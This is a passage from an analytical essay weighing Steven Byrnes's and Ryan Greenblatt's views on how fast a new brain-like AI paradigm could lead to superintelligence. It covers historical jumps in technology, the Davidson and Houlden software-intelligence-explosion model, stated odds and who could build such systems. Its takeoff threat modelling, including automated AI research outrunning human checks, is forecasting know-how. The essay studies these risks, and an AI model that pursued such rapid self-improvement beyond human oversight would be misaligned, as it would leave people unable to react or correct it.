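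Greenblatt suggests that this obstacle could be wasted compute, but it could also be missing ideas. The commenter who suggested that the brain might combine 20 separate innovations noted that the genome has plenty of room for 20, and that the cortex's six layers, with their different neurons and connections, could account for six. Since each innovation had to be useful when evolution added it, a system with only some of them might be about as capable as an unskilled worker, and its developers would still have a lot to discover.

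If there are 20 innovations, the remaining research is

person-years = innovations still missing × person-years to find each one

| Innovations in place when the system first impresses people | 3 person-years each | 30 person-years each | 300 person-years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| 15 | 15 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 45 | 450 | 4,500 |

Only four of these twelve results fall within Byrnes's 30 person-years. His estimate requires that nearly all of the innovations be in place before anyone is impressed, or that the remaining ones take little work to find, and he argues for both.

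On the first point, he thinks a system that lacked any essential part of the brain would do nothing that LLMs can't. The comparison with a steam engine copied part by part supports this view, since the copy may not run until the last part is in place.

The commenter who made that comparison also suggested that rats may already have all the basic innovations. To get from a rat's brain to a human one, evolution also had to supply extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer, whereas a researcher can scale up an AI by changing one number and buying more chips. The commenter who proposed the 20 innovations conceded that one of them might provide most of the benefit, in which case the AI would suddenly become useful when researchers found that one.

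These arguments make a late and sudden success plausible, but they depend on researchers copying the brain. If researchers instead reinvent its algorithm by trial and error, they will keep whatever improves their results, much as evolution did, so they would be more likely to have partly useful systems along the way.

Byrnes's fourth reason is that he expects each innovation to be easy to find. Neuroscientists have published around 100,000 papers on the minute details of how the brain works, and he expects that once people understand the outline of the brain's algorithm, they can look up whatever is missing. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

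So far, the papers haven't shown which details matter. Byrnes himself reports that there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them have no practical use. The developers of HRM, the small puzzle-solving network, thought its brain-inspired rhythms were important, but tests showed that they contributed little. A correct outline would help, because researchers would know what each part of the brain was for, but they would still have to build and test each part. If 10 innovations were missing and each took five attempts, the testing alone would take almost two years, assuming two-week training runs done one after another.

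### Whether the new method would first appear as part of an LLM

Greenblatt expects an early, weak version of the new paradigm to be used with LLMs. For example, the LLM might supply knowledge and language while the new part learned from experience. Each improvement in the new part would make the whole system somewhat better, so progress might speed up but would continue from the existing trend. The new part would also earn money and attract researchers long before it could do much without an LLM.

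Byrnes doubts that adding parts of a brain-like system to an LLM would help much. He thinks that the cortex's algorithm matters most, and that the brain's other components are either useless to an LLM or, like feedback loops and learning from reward, long familiar to LLM developers. He compares a component of the next paradigm to a heat tile, which is essential on a spacecraft but useless on an aeroplane.

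A reader who had built models of the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, expected the opposite. This reader thought that LLMs seemed to lack any equivalent of the areas below the cortex, so AGI would probably look like an LLM with extra parts. Nobody can tell who is right without knowing what the cortex does.

Byrnes also uses a thought experiment to argue against mixing in imitation. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she will probably say "Huh?" and ask what he means. An LLM trained on the same conversation would instead become more likely to say what Bob said in the same situation. Byrnes imagines a module in Alice's head that made her automatically repeat Bob in this way, and expects that it would hinder her understanding, even though being able to predict what he would say is useful to her.

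Greenblatt answers that he doesn't mean this, and that LLMs often don't work this way either. Training on random collections of computer code makes an LLM better at many other tasks, so it learns more than which phrase to repeat. He thinks people learn from others in a similar way, mostly without noticing, and that LLMs benefit more because they see much more data and remember it better. Developers also only need to find some way to use the data, and they can change the brain's algorithm to do it.

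Greenblatt has the stronger case, because he needs only one form of imitation to help, and the thought experiment shows only that one crude form would be harmful. DeepMind's first successful Go programs used human games, although its later ones did better without them. Byrnes can reply that a mixture no better than an LLM wouldn't count as the start of takeoff. His estimate would then stand, but governments and companies would see more beforehand than he suggests.

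Byrnes compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo, while calling the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the analogy held, LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best people within a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. That takeoff would be fast, but very different from one started by a few people with a graphics card in a world much like today's.

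Even if early versions were useful, their developers might not release them. Byrnes expects the research to need so little compute that developers wouldn't need revenue to fund it. An engineer could spend a month making the current version much better instead of turning it into a product. This argument works for a small team with patient backers, but it is weaker for companies such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, whose investors will want to see results.

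### Teaching LLMs to keep learning

Continual learning is an obvious ability to add to LLMs, and developers have made some progress without a new paradigm. They usually leave the network unchanged and manage the text it is given. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the help of OpenAI's memory features, which shows that an LLM can learn a small new game this way.

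Byrnes accepts that LLMs can learn from the text in front of them but doubts that this kind of learning will scale. A mathematician who invents a concept plays with it for months, until it is second nature, and then builds the next concept on top of it. Byrnes doesn't think an LLM could do this for one new field after another if all the new knowledge had to stay in its notes. He thinks the network itself would have to keep changing.

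Developers can change the network by training it further on its own output, but this alone teaches it nothing. Suppose the model gives answer *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the training is ideal. After one round,

new probability of answer *i* ∝ *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely answers when it produces the training text. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, because the model already predicts its own answers perfectly. At 0.5 the formula squares each probability. If the model starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The model becomes almost certain of an answer that was only slightly more likely at the start, whether or not it is correct. At temperatures above 1, the two answers move towards 50%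 each.

To learn anything, the model needs a way to keep good answers and discard bad ones. This is easy where a program can check the results. SOAR, a puzzle-solving system that improves by training on its own attempts, can run each candidate program on the worked examples and check whether it produces the right grids. Most knowledge can't be checked this way. Byrnes expects that an LLM would then train on some of its own mistakes, become confident in them, and make more mistakes as a result.

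One reader replied that this needn't happen if the LLM did real work, with experiments and human reviewers to correct it. Another suggested that the learning could happen between generations of models, just as human knowledge grows partly because each generation teaches the next. If a million copies of one model each worked for a week, the company could train the next model a month later on about 19,000 years of experience. Byrnes thinks this is equivalent to updating one model and would fail for the same reason, but he says we will find out soon.

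Byrnes also cites an experiment on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The answers that models found on their first attempt after this training were usually among their first thousand attempts before it. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The experiment suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He warns that researchers outside the large companies may not have access to the best methods, so the result may not apply to the newest models.

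The evidence on continual learning favours Greenblatt in one respect, because useful partial versions of this ability have already reached the market as improvements to LLMs. But none of these results shows a network that keeps rewriting itself and improving across many fields. Byrnes considers that ability decisive, and it could still arrive suddenly.

### How often technologies have jumped ahead

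Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His examples of inventions that people could have made much earlier include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine that produces 800 has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, since some trends were too irregular for them to tell.

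| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, clear break | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, clear break | 14 | 12 |

About a third of the trends therefore contain at least one very large and clear jump. This share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked technologies they expected to have jumped. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were very large, clear jumps. Neither of the study's two AI trends contains a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was image recognition, where AI Impacts compared AlexNet with the previous two years of competition results.

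Ten events caused all the very large, clear jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) tries to explain each one. Some happened because nobody had wanted such a thing before. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 times higher than any earlier gun on record, but it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. This kind of jump is unlikely in AI, where many companies compete to improve the same abilities and have probably used the easy improvements already. There is less competition to improve a method that most of them ignore, so Byrnes's scenario remains possible.

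Two of the ten jumps followed discoveries in basic science, which makes them better comparisons for a new paradigm. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. But the Manhattan Project was a large effort that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and it isn't clear that the first bombs were more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

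The other discovery was in superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists thought their theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a new kind of material that worked at around that temperature. A related one worked above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. This is close to what Byrnes expects of AI, a modest first result and then rapid progress once people know where to look. The new materials also sped up progress from 0.4 kelvin a year to 5.7, and Greenblatt allows that a new paradigm could speed up AI progress similarly.

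A new method can also be far ahead on one measure and behind on others. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

The study is less informative about takeoff than its size suggests, because it excludes jumps worth less than ten years of progress. At Greenblatt's rates, LLMs gain about 1.4 SD a year. A new method that crossed the whole human range of 5 SD overnight would be only three and a half years ahead of that trend, too little for AI Impacts to count. A jump can therefore be small by historical standards and still leave people almost no time to react. The record does support a low starting probability for jumps worth decades of progress.

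Several of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved every year after 1903, but they didn't make crossing the Atlantic any faster until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Two pilots did this in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

AI could have a similar threshold at the point where people no longer need to check its work. If an AI does an accounting job for $1 and a person charges $30 to check it, the job costs $31. Making the AI more accurate saves almost nothing as long as someone still has to check everything. Once its work is reliable enough to use unchecked, the cost falls to $1. Continual learning could therefore improve gradually for years and still transform the economy abruptly.

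Such a jump could be predictable. Grace notes that people could have predicted the leap in speed that came with intercontinental missiles, because rocket speeds were already rising faster than aeroplane speeds. Similarly, people might predict a jump from a new AI paradigm by measuring how fast its weak early versions improve while LLMs are still better at nearly everything.

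## When such a system could automate AI research

Working without human checks would matter more in AI research than in accounting, because an AI that can do research without people can work on its own successor. Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about when a new paradigm would be able to do this, and many other researchers expect LLMs to do it first.

### Three possible orders of events

Greenblatt expects an inefficient early version of the new paradigm to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In the meantime, automated researchers could do much of the work of reducing the compute the method needs.

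Byrnes expects the new method to pass the point where it could automate AI research so quickly that automation would only shorten the end of a takeoff he already expects to last two years at most. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he doubts that the developers would use the system much, even inside their own organisation. They might still be testing it when it became superintelligent.

The difference between the two cases matters to safety researchers, many of whom hope that AIs which are good at research, but not yet too dangerous, will do much of their work for them. Byrnes thinks that any next-paradigm AI able to help them would find it much easier to invent ASI, because that would by then take only a little more trial and error, whereas making ASI safe would require new concepts and the ability to foresee unfamiliar problems. If Greenblatt is right, such AIs would have a year or more to work on safety,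 provided their owners chose to use them for it.

The third possibility is that LLMs automate AI research and then discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes doesn't think this will happen, because he expects LLMs to remain research tools, like Google or the programming toolkit PyTorch. He also says he isn't sure he would care if it did. Nearly everyone in AI safety already works on LLMs, and he wants to study the world after the new paradigm arrives, whether people or LLMs discover it.

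The second answer is a good reason for him to choose a different research topic, but it conflicts with much of his picture of takeoff. If LLMs found the new paradigm, the discoverer would be a company with a huge automated workforce and a large data centre, not a niche group with a few enthusiasts. People would also have seen AI transform at least one profession before the new paradigm appeared.

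### From the median researcher to the best few

An AI as good as the median employee of an AI company could do a lot of research but probably couldn't replace the whole staff, since the best researchers achieve much more than the median one. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt places the median employee about 1.5 SD above the median of a wider field of two million people, and the best few at about 4.5 SD. The AI would have to cross the 3 SD between them. With his figures of 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute and 1.2 such increases a year, that takes

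3 / (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 2.1 years

At 5 SD per tenfold increase, it would take 3 / (5 × 1.2) = 0.5 years, or six months.

These times assume that AI progress continues at its mid-2025 pace. AIs at the level of a median researcher would probably speed that up. If progress were three times as fast, the two years would shrink to about eight months and the six months to about two. The times would also be shorter if LLMs were already helping researchers when the new paradigm arrived.

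A hardware overhang could remove the interval. Crossing 3 SD takes about 320 times as much compute if each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SD, but only four times as much if it adds 5 SD. A company that reached the median researcher's level with 1/5,000 of its available compute could therefore cross the 3 SD in one larger run, if the method worked at that scale. The median-level version might then never do any research, as Byrnes expects. If the first version needed all of the largest computer, the interval would be long enough for people to notice that version and use it.

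### Whether LLMs could automate the research first

LLM agents can already do much of a programmer's work. A software engineer who interviewed Byrnes in early 2026 said he hardly looked at his own code any more. He told an agent what to change, and in half an hour it could finish a job that would have taken him a weekend.

Programming is only part of research, though. Full automation by Greenblatt's standard would involve almost no people, so AI would also have to choose the questions and judge the results.

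Byrnes doubts that LLMs will get that far. He restated his argument in 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (RL is reinforcement learning). A network gets a correction for every word in the imitation stage, but in reinforcement learning it may run for several minutes before it gets a single grade. He therefore thinks that reinforcement learning changes a network much less, even with as much compute.

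From this he concludes that LLMs will do well wherever their training data contains something similar enough, which includes most everyday software, but will struggle with work that builds on ideas missing from that data. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, an LLM would be worse at using it than he was. He also warns against generalising from LLMs' progress in coding, since AI companies have concentrated on coding and spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training material.

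Byrnes admitted in early 2026 that LLMs could do more than he would have guessed. One reader of his restatement thought the evidence supported only the weaker claim that LLMs get their basic concepts from imitation and that reinforcement learning then reshapes them to varying degrees. This claim leaves open how much more capable further reinforcement learning could make LLMs.

LLMs might also help find a new paradigm without coming up with the key idea. If an agent did all the engineering, one person with an unusual idea could test it in a day instead of a month, a much bigger change than a better search engine would bring. Byrnes's comparison of LLMs to ordinary tools already seems to understate their usefulness, at least for programming, though he may still be right that people will have to supply the idea.

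### What automated researchers would add

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled what would happen after AI research was fully automated. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that compute stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software, meaning better algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model.

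Progress would not become 900 times faster. Thirty people working side by side achieve less than one person working 30 times as fast, because they duplicate effort and wait for each other. All the AIs would also have to share the same chips for their experiments. A simple economic model estimates the speed-up as

30<sup>0.3</sup> (more researchers) × 30<sup>0.5</sup> (faster thinking) ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

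Interviews with AI researchers led to estimates between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AIs would already have made the easiest improvements.

Whether progress then accelerated further would depend on the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers, but each new improvement is harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty:

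next doubling time = current doubling time × 2<sup>0.3 × (1/*r* − 1)</sup>

| Returns to research (*r*) | Each doubling of software compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (lowest estimate) | takes 37% longer |
| 1.0 | takes the same time |
| 1.2 (median) | takes 3% less time |
| 3.6 (highest estimate) | takes 14% less time |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 11 days. They also assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, which makes three years of AI progress equal to 24 software doublings. At 11 days each, the 24 doublings would take about nine months, even without further acceleration. In the model, *r* falls as software gets closer to its limits, so any acceleration eventually ends.

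Across many runs with different values, the model gave about a 60% chance that a company would make more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of making the same progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. Greenblatt's own median estimate is about five years of progress in the first year. At his rates, that is a millionfold increase in effective compute and a gain of about 7 SD.

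He imagines starting with 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and 50 times as fast. Each copy would think and write about five times faster than a person and would work day and night. The rest of the speedup would come from better coordination and from switching to smaller models for easy steps. After a year there would be 20 million copies, each 200 times as fast as a person.

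### Whether returns would be higher for a new paradigm

The median of 1.2 for *r* is adjusted from a figure for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because better training also makes AIs more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers to invent new methods for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would be gone by 2030.

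The last two reductions might not apply to a new paradigm. If the method first worked on a small part of a large data centre, researchers would have several new scales of computer to explore. Most of the easy improvements would also remain, because hardly anyone would have worked on the method. Without these two reductions, *r* would be about 3, and each software doubling would at first take about 13% less time than the one before. This is weak evidence that acceleration would be faster than the model suggests, because the other adjustments also come from existing AI and could be wrong for a new method.

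The amount of progress also depends on how far software is from its limits. As a rough guess, Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI to fully automate AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup>. Training could then become 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more efficient before it matched human learning. Their range is two to six orders of magnitude.

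They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, for a total of 6 to 16. The largest potential gain, a factor of 10 to 100,000, comes from more experience, because the brain has far too little data for its size by the standards of LLMs. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. A computer also avoids some of the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions, which could add a factor of 3 to 100. They describe the distance to the limits as a "massive remaining uncertainty".

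Greenblatt's first version would learn 1,000 times less efficiently than the brain, so it would begin three OOMs below human level, close to the middle of their range. Byrnes's would begin at about human level and skip this stage, but even after that efficient start it would have four to ten OOMs left to gain. At 1.2 SD per OOM, four OOMs would add almost 5 SD, about the width of the human range.

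Automation would also shorten the time it takes to go from needing a big cluster to needing only a gaming card. Reducing the compute for a training run from 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to Byrnes's 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> takes about 14 halvings. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the compute needed for a given ability had recently been halving every six months. At that rate, 14 halvings would take seven years. They would take three and a half years if automation doubled the rate, about ten months if it made it eight times as fast, and less than three months if it made it 32 times as fast. Greenblatt's "more than a year" is therefore plausible only if the early systems automate just part of the research or the speed-up is fairly modest.

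### Whether experiments would hold progress up

Automated researchers would produce ideas much faster than a company could test them if each test occupied a large part of its data centre. Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula in which one input can only partly replace another:

speed of progress = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*L* is research labour and *C* is compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is negative, adding labour without adding compute increases research output only up to a limit.

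| ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour and the same compute | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
| close to 0 | 30x | no ceiling |

A small change in ρ therefore turns a modest speed-up into an enormous one. All of these figures would be lower if they included the inefficiency of working in parallel.

One critic of this approach pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that extra chips would hardly help. Yet companies keep buying chips, and their researchers keep asking for more. The critic also imagined a company whose researchers all thought ten times more slowly. That company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and it would be a strange coincidence if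 the benefit of faster thinking ended exactly at human speed.

A defender of the formula accepted much of this but suggested counting experiments instead of compute. The most informative experiments may be those that use at least about 1% of the compute of the largest training run. The number of such experiments has probably not grown, because the largest training runs have grown as fast as companies' total compute. AI researchers have also told interviewers that their progress would be about 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, which suggests that compute is important but far from the only limit.

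A paradigm that needs little compute would loosen this limit. Suppose a company can spend 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year on experiments. If a full training run takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as in Greenblatt's estimate of the first version, the company can do only about 330 experiments a year at 1% of that size. If a full run takes 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, it can do 50,000 full runs a year. The company would be limited by its researchers' time rather than by chips, so replacing the researchers with much faster AIs would help a great deal.

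The time each experiment takes would still matter. After automation as Davidson and Houlden define it, a company with 1,000 researchers would do the equivalent of 900,000 person-years of work a year. At that rate, the remaining research, which Byrnes puts at 30 person-years at most, would take 17 minutes. That is impossible if any step requires a new training run. If each run takes two weeks, the company can do only 26 in succession each year, however many it does in parallel. Smaller tests and faster training would help. When Davidson and Houlden allowed for the time needed to train each new generation of AIs, their results hardly changed, because some of the efficiency gains went into shortening training.

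Automated research would therefore speed up a low-compute paradigm the most, if a lot were left to discover. Byrnes thinks very little would be left, so automation plays a small part in his account. Whether he is right would also matter less to a company with an automated workforce, because it could do thousands of person-years of thinking in a few days and would then be waiting mainly for experiments.

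### Models that leave out new paradigms

Davidson's earlier estimate of about three years for takeoff came from a broader model, published with Open Philanthropy in 2023, that includes growing investment and better chips as well as better algorithms. In this model, even partial automation can matter a lot. In his best-guess scenario, going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research, but about five years if AI does more and more of the research along the way.

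For improving AI software and hardware, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 4.3 years when he varied his assumptions, with an 80% chance that it would take between 1.6 and 14.6 years. This is longer than for the whole economy because AI research may be easier to automate, and so may reach 20% much earlier.

But this model excludes new paradigms by assumption. It assumes that enough compute would have produced AGI with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. If Byrnes is right that LLMs lack something no amount of compute can supply, the model can't predict when AGI will arrive. So its median date for AGI, 2043, is not evidence for or against his scenario.

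Davidson and Houlden also leave out radical paradigm shifts. They think 30 years of progress in a single year would require either implausibly large efficiency gains or a major new paradigm, and they consider the new paradigm more likely. Progress could be much faster than anything in the model if automated LLM researchers found such a paradigm, or much slower if LLMs stopped improving soon after automating research.

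### Stated odds and dates

Greenblatt gave several probabilities in 2025, and each depends on different conditions.

| Event | Odds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A team with fewer than 32 top-end chips gets from unimpressive results to ASI in under two weeks | 3% | No better-funded group has built powerful AI first, and other groups aren't deliberately holding back |
| AI suddenly jumps by at least two years' worth of progress | 10% | Before AI fully automates AI research |
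| The same kind of jump | 20% | At any time before AI is extremely superintelligent |
| LLMs are the main route to full automation of AI research | 65% | If AGI arrives before 2035 |
| AGI arrives within ten years | 20% | If progress in LLMs fizzles out |

He estimates that a jump of two years' progress is perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. At 1.2 SD per tenfold increase, that is about 3 SD, the distance from the median AI company researcher to the best few. He is known in this debate as the defender of gradual progress, but he gives a one-in-ten chance to a jump that could take AI across that distance at once. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

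He would raise the 3% slightly to allow for other people's opinions. It is so low partly because companies have invested enormous sums in AI. Gradual takeoff predicts such investment, while the older "brain in a box" scenario makes no prediction about it, so he treats the investment as evidence of about two to one for gradual takeoff. That would lower someone's probability for Byrnes's kind of scenario from 50% to 33%, but only from 90% to 82%.

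He is also unsure of his 65%, and could imagine changing it to anything between 30% and 90%. He gives LLMs alone a much lower chance of reaching ASI, perhaps 30%. The difference allows a substantial chance that LLMs automate research and another method then takes over. One commenter thought 2030 to 2032 would be a better test date than 2035, because compute growth must slow around then and developers will run short of new text. If LLMs hadn't automated AI research by that time, the commenter would take it as strong evidence that a new paradigm was necessary.

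In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that ASI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between about 2030 and 2050, though he doesn't rule out earlier or later dates. He points out to people who expect it later that it took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Much of that time went into building huge data centres and training experts, which the next paradigm could reuse or do without. To people who expect ASI sooner, he says that current research on alternatives doesn't look close enough to succeed within five years, and that difficult problems sometimes remain unsolved for decades.

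Another reader saw no compelling reason to expect a new paradigm within ten years if LLMs failed, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its algorithm. Greenblatt answered that researchers could now run many experiments that each used as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. He didn't think this argument alone justified odds above 25% for the next ten years. The reader asked why a lifetime was the right comparison when evolution used vastly more compute. Greenblatt agreed that evolution deserved some weight, but thought its inefficiency reduced that weight.

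LLMs could also lead to the new paradigm sooner. If a company used them to fully automate AI research before 2030, the LLMs could start looking for it before Byrnes's range begins. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers in 2030, his description of LLMs as research tools will seem much more accurate.

### Who could build such a system

If the first system that can automate research needs a training run as large as Greenblatt expects, only a handful of companies and governments could build it. Their advantage might be brief, because with an eightfold speed-up, automated research could cut the cost of the run from $200 million to $200,000 in about eight months. Many start-ups and universities could then afford it. A government that wanted to regulate the technology while only a few organisations had it would therefore have to act quickly.

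If Byrnes is right, the training run would cost about $13,000 at the same prices, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once the method was known and developed. The important work before then would be people testing small models and publishing the results. He considers government regulation of this work too unlikely to be worth discussing.

If LLMs discover the new paradigm, the first company to have it will probably be one of the few able to run thousands of automated researchers. Those researchers would need a large data centre, even if the method they found needed only a few chips. The company would have a strong reason to keep the method secret, since anyone who learned it could build the system without a large data centre.
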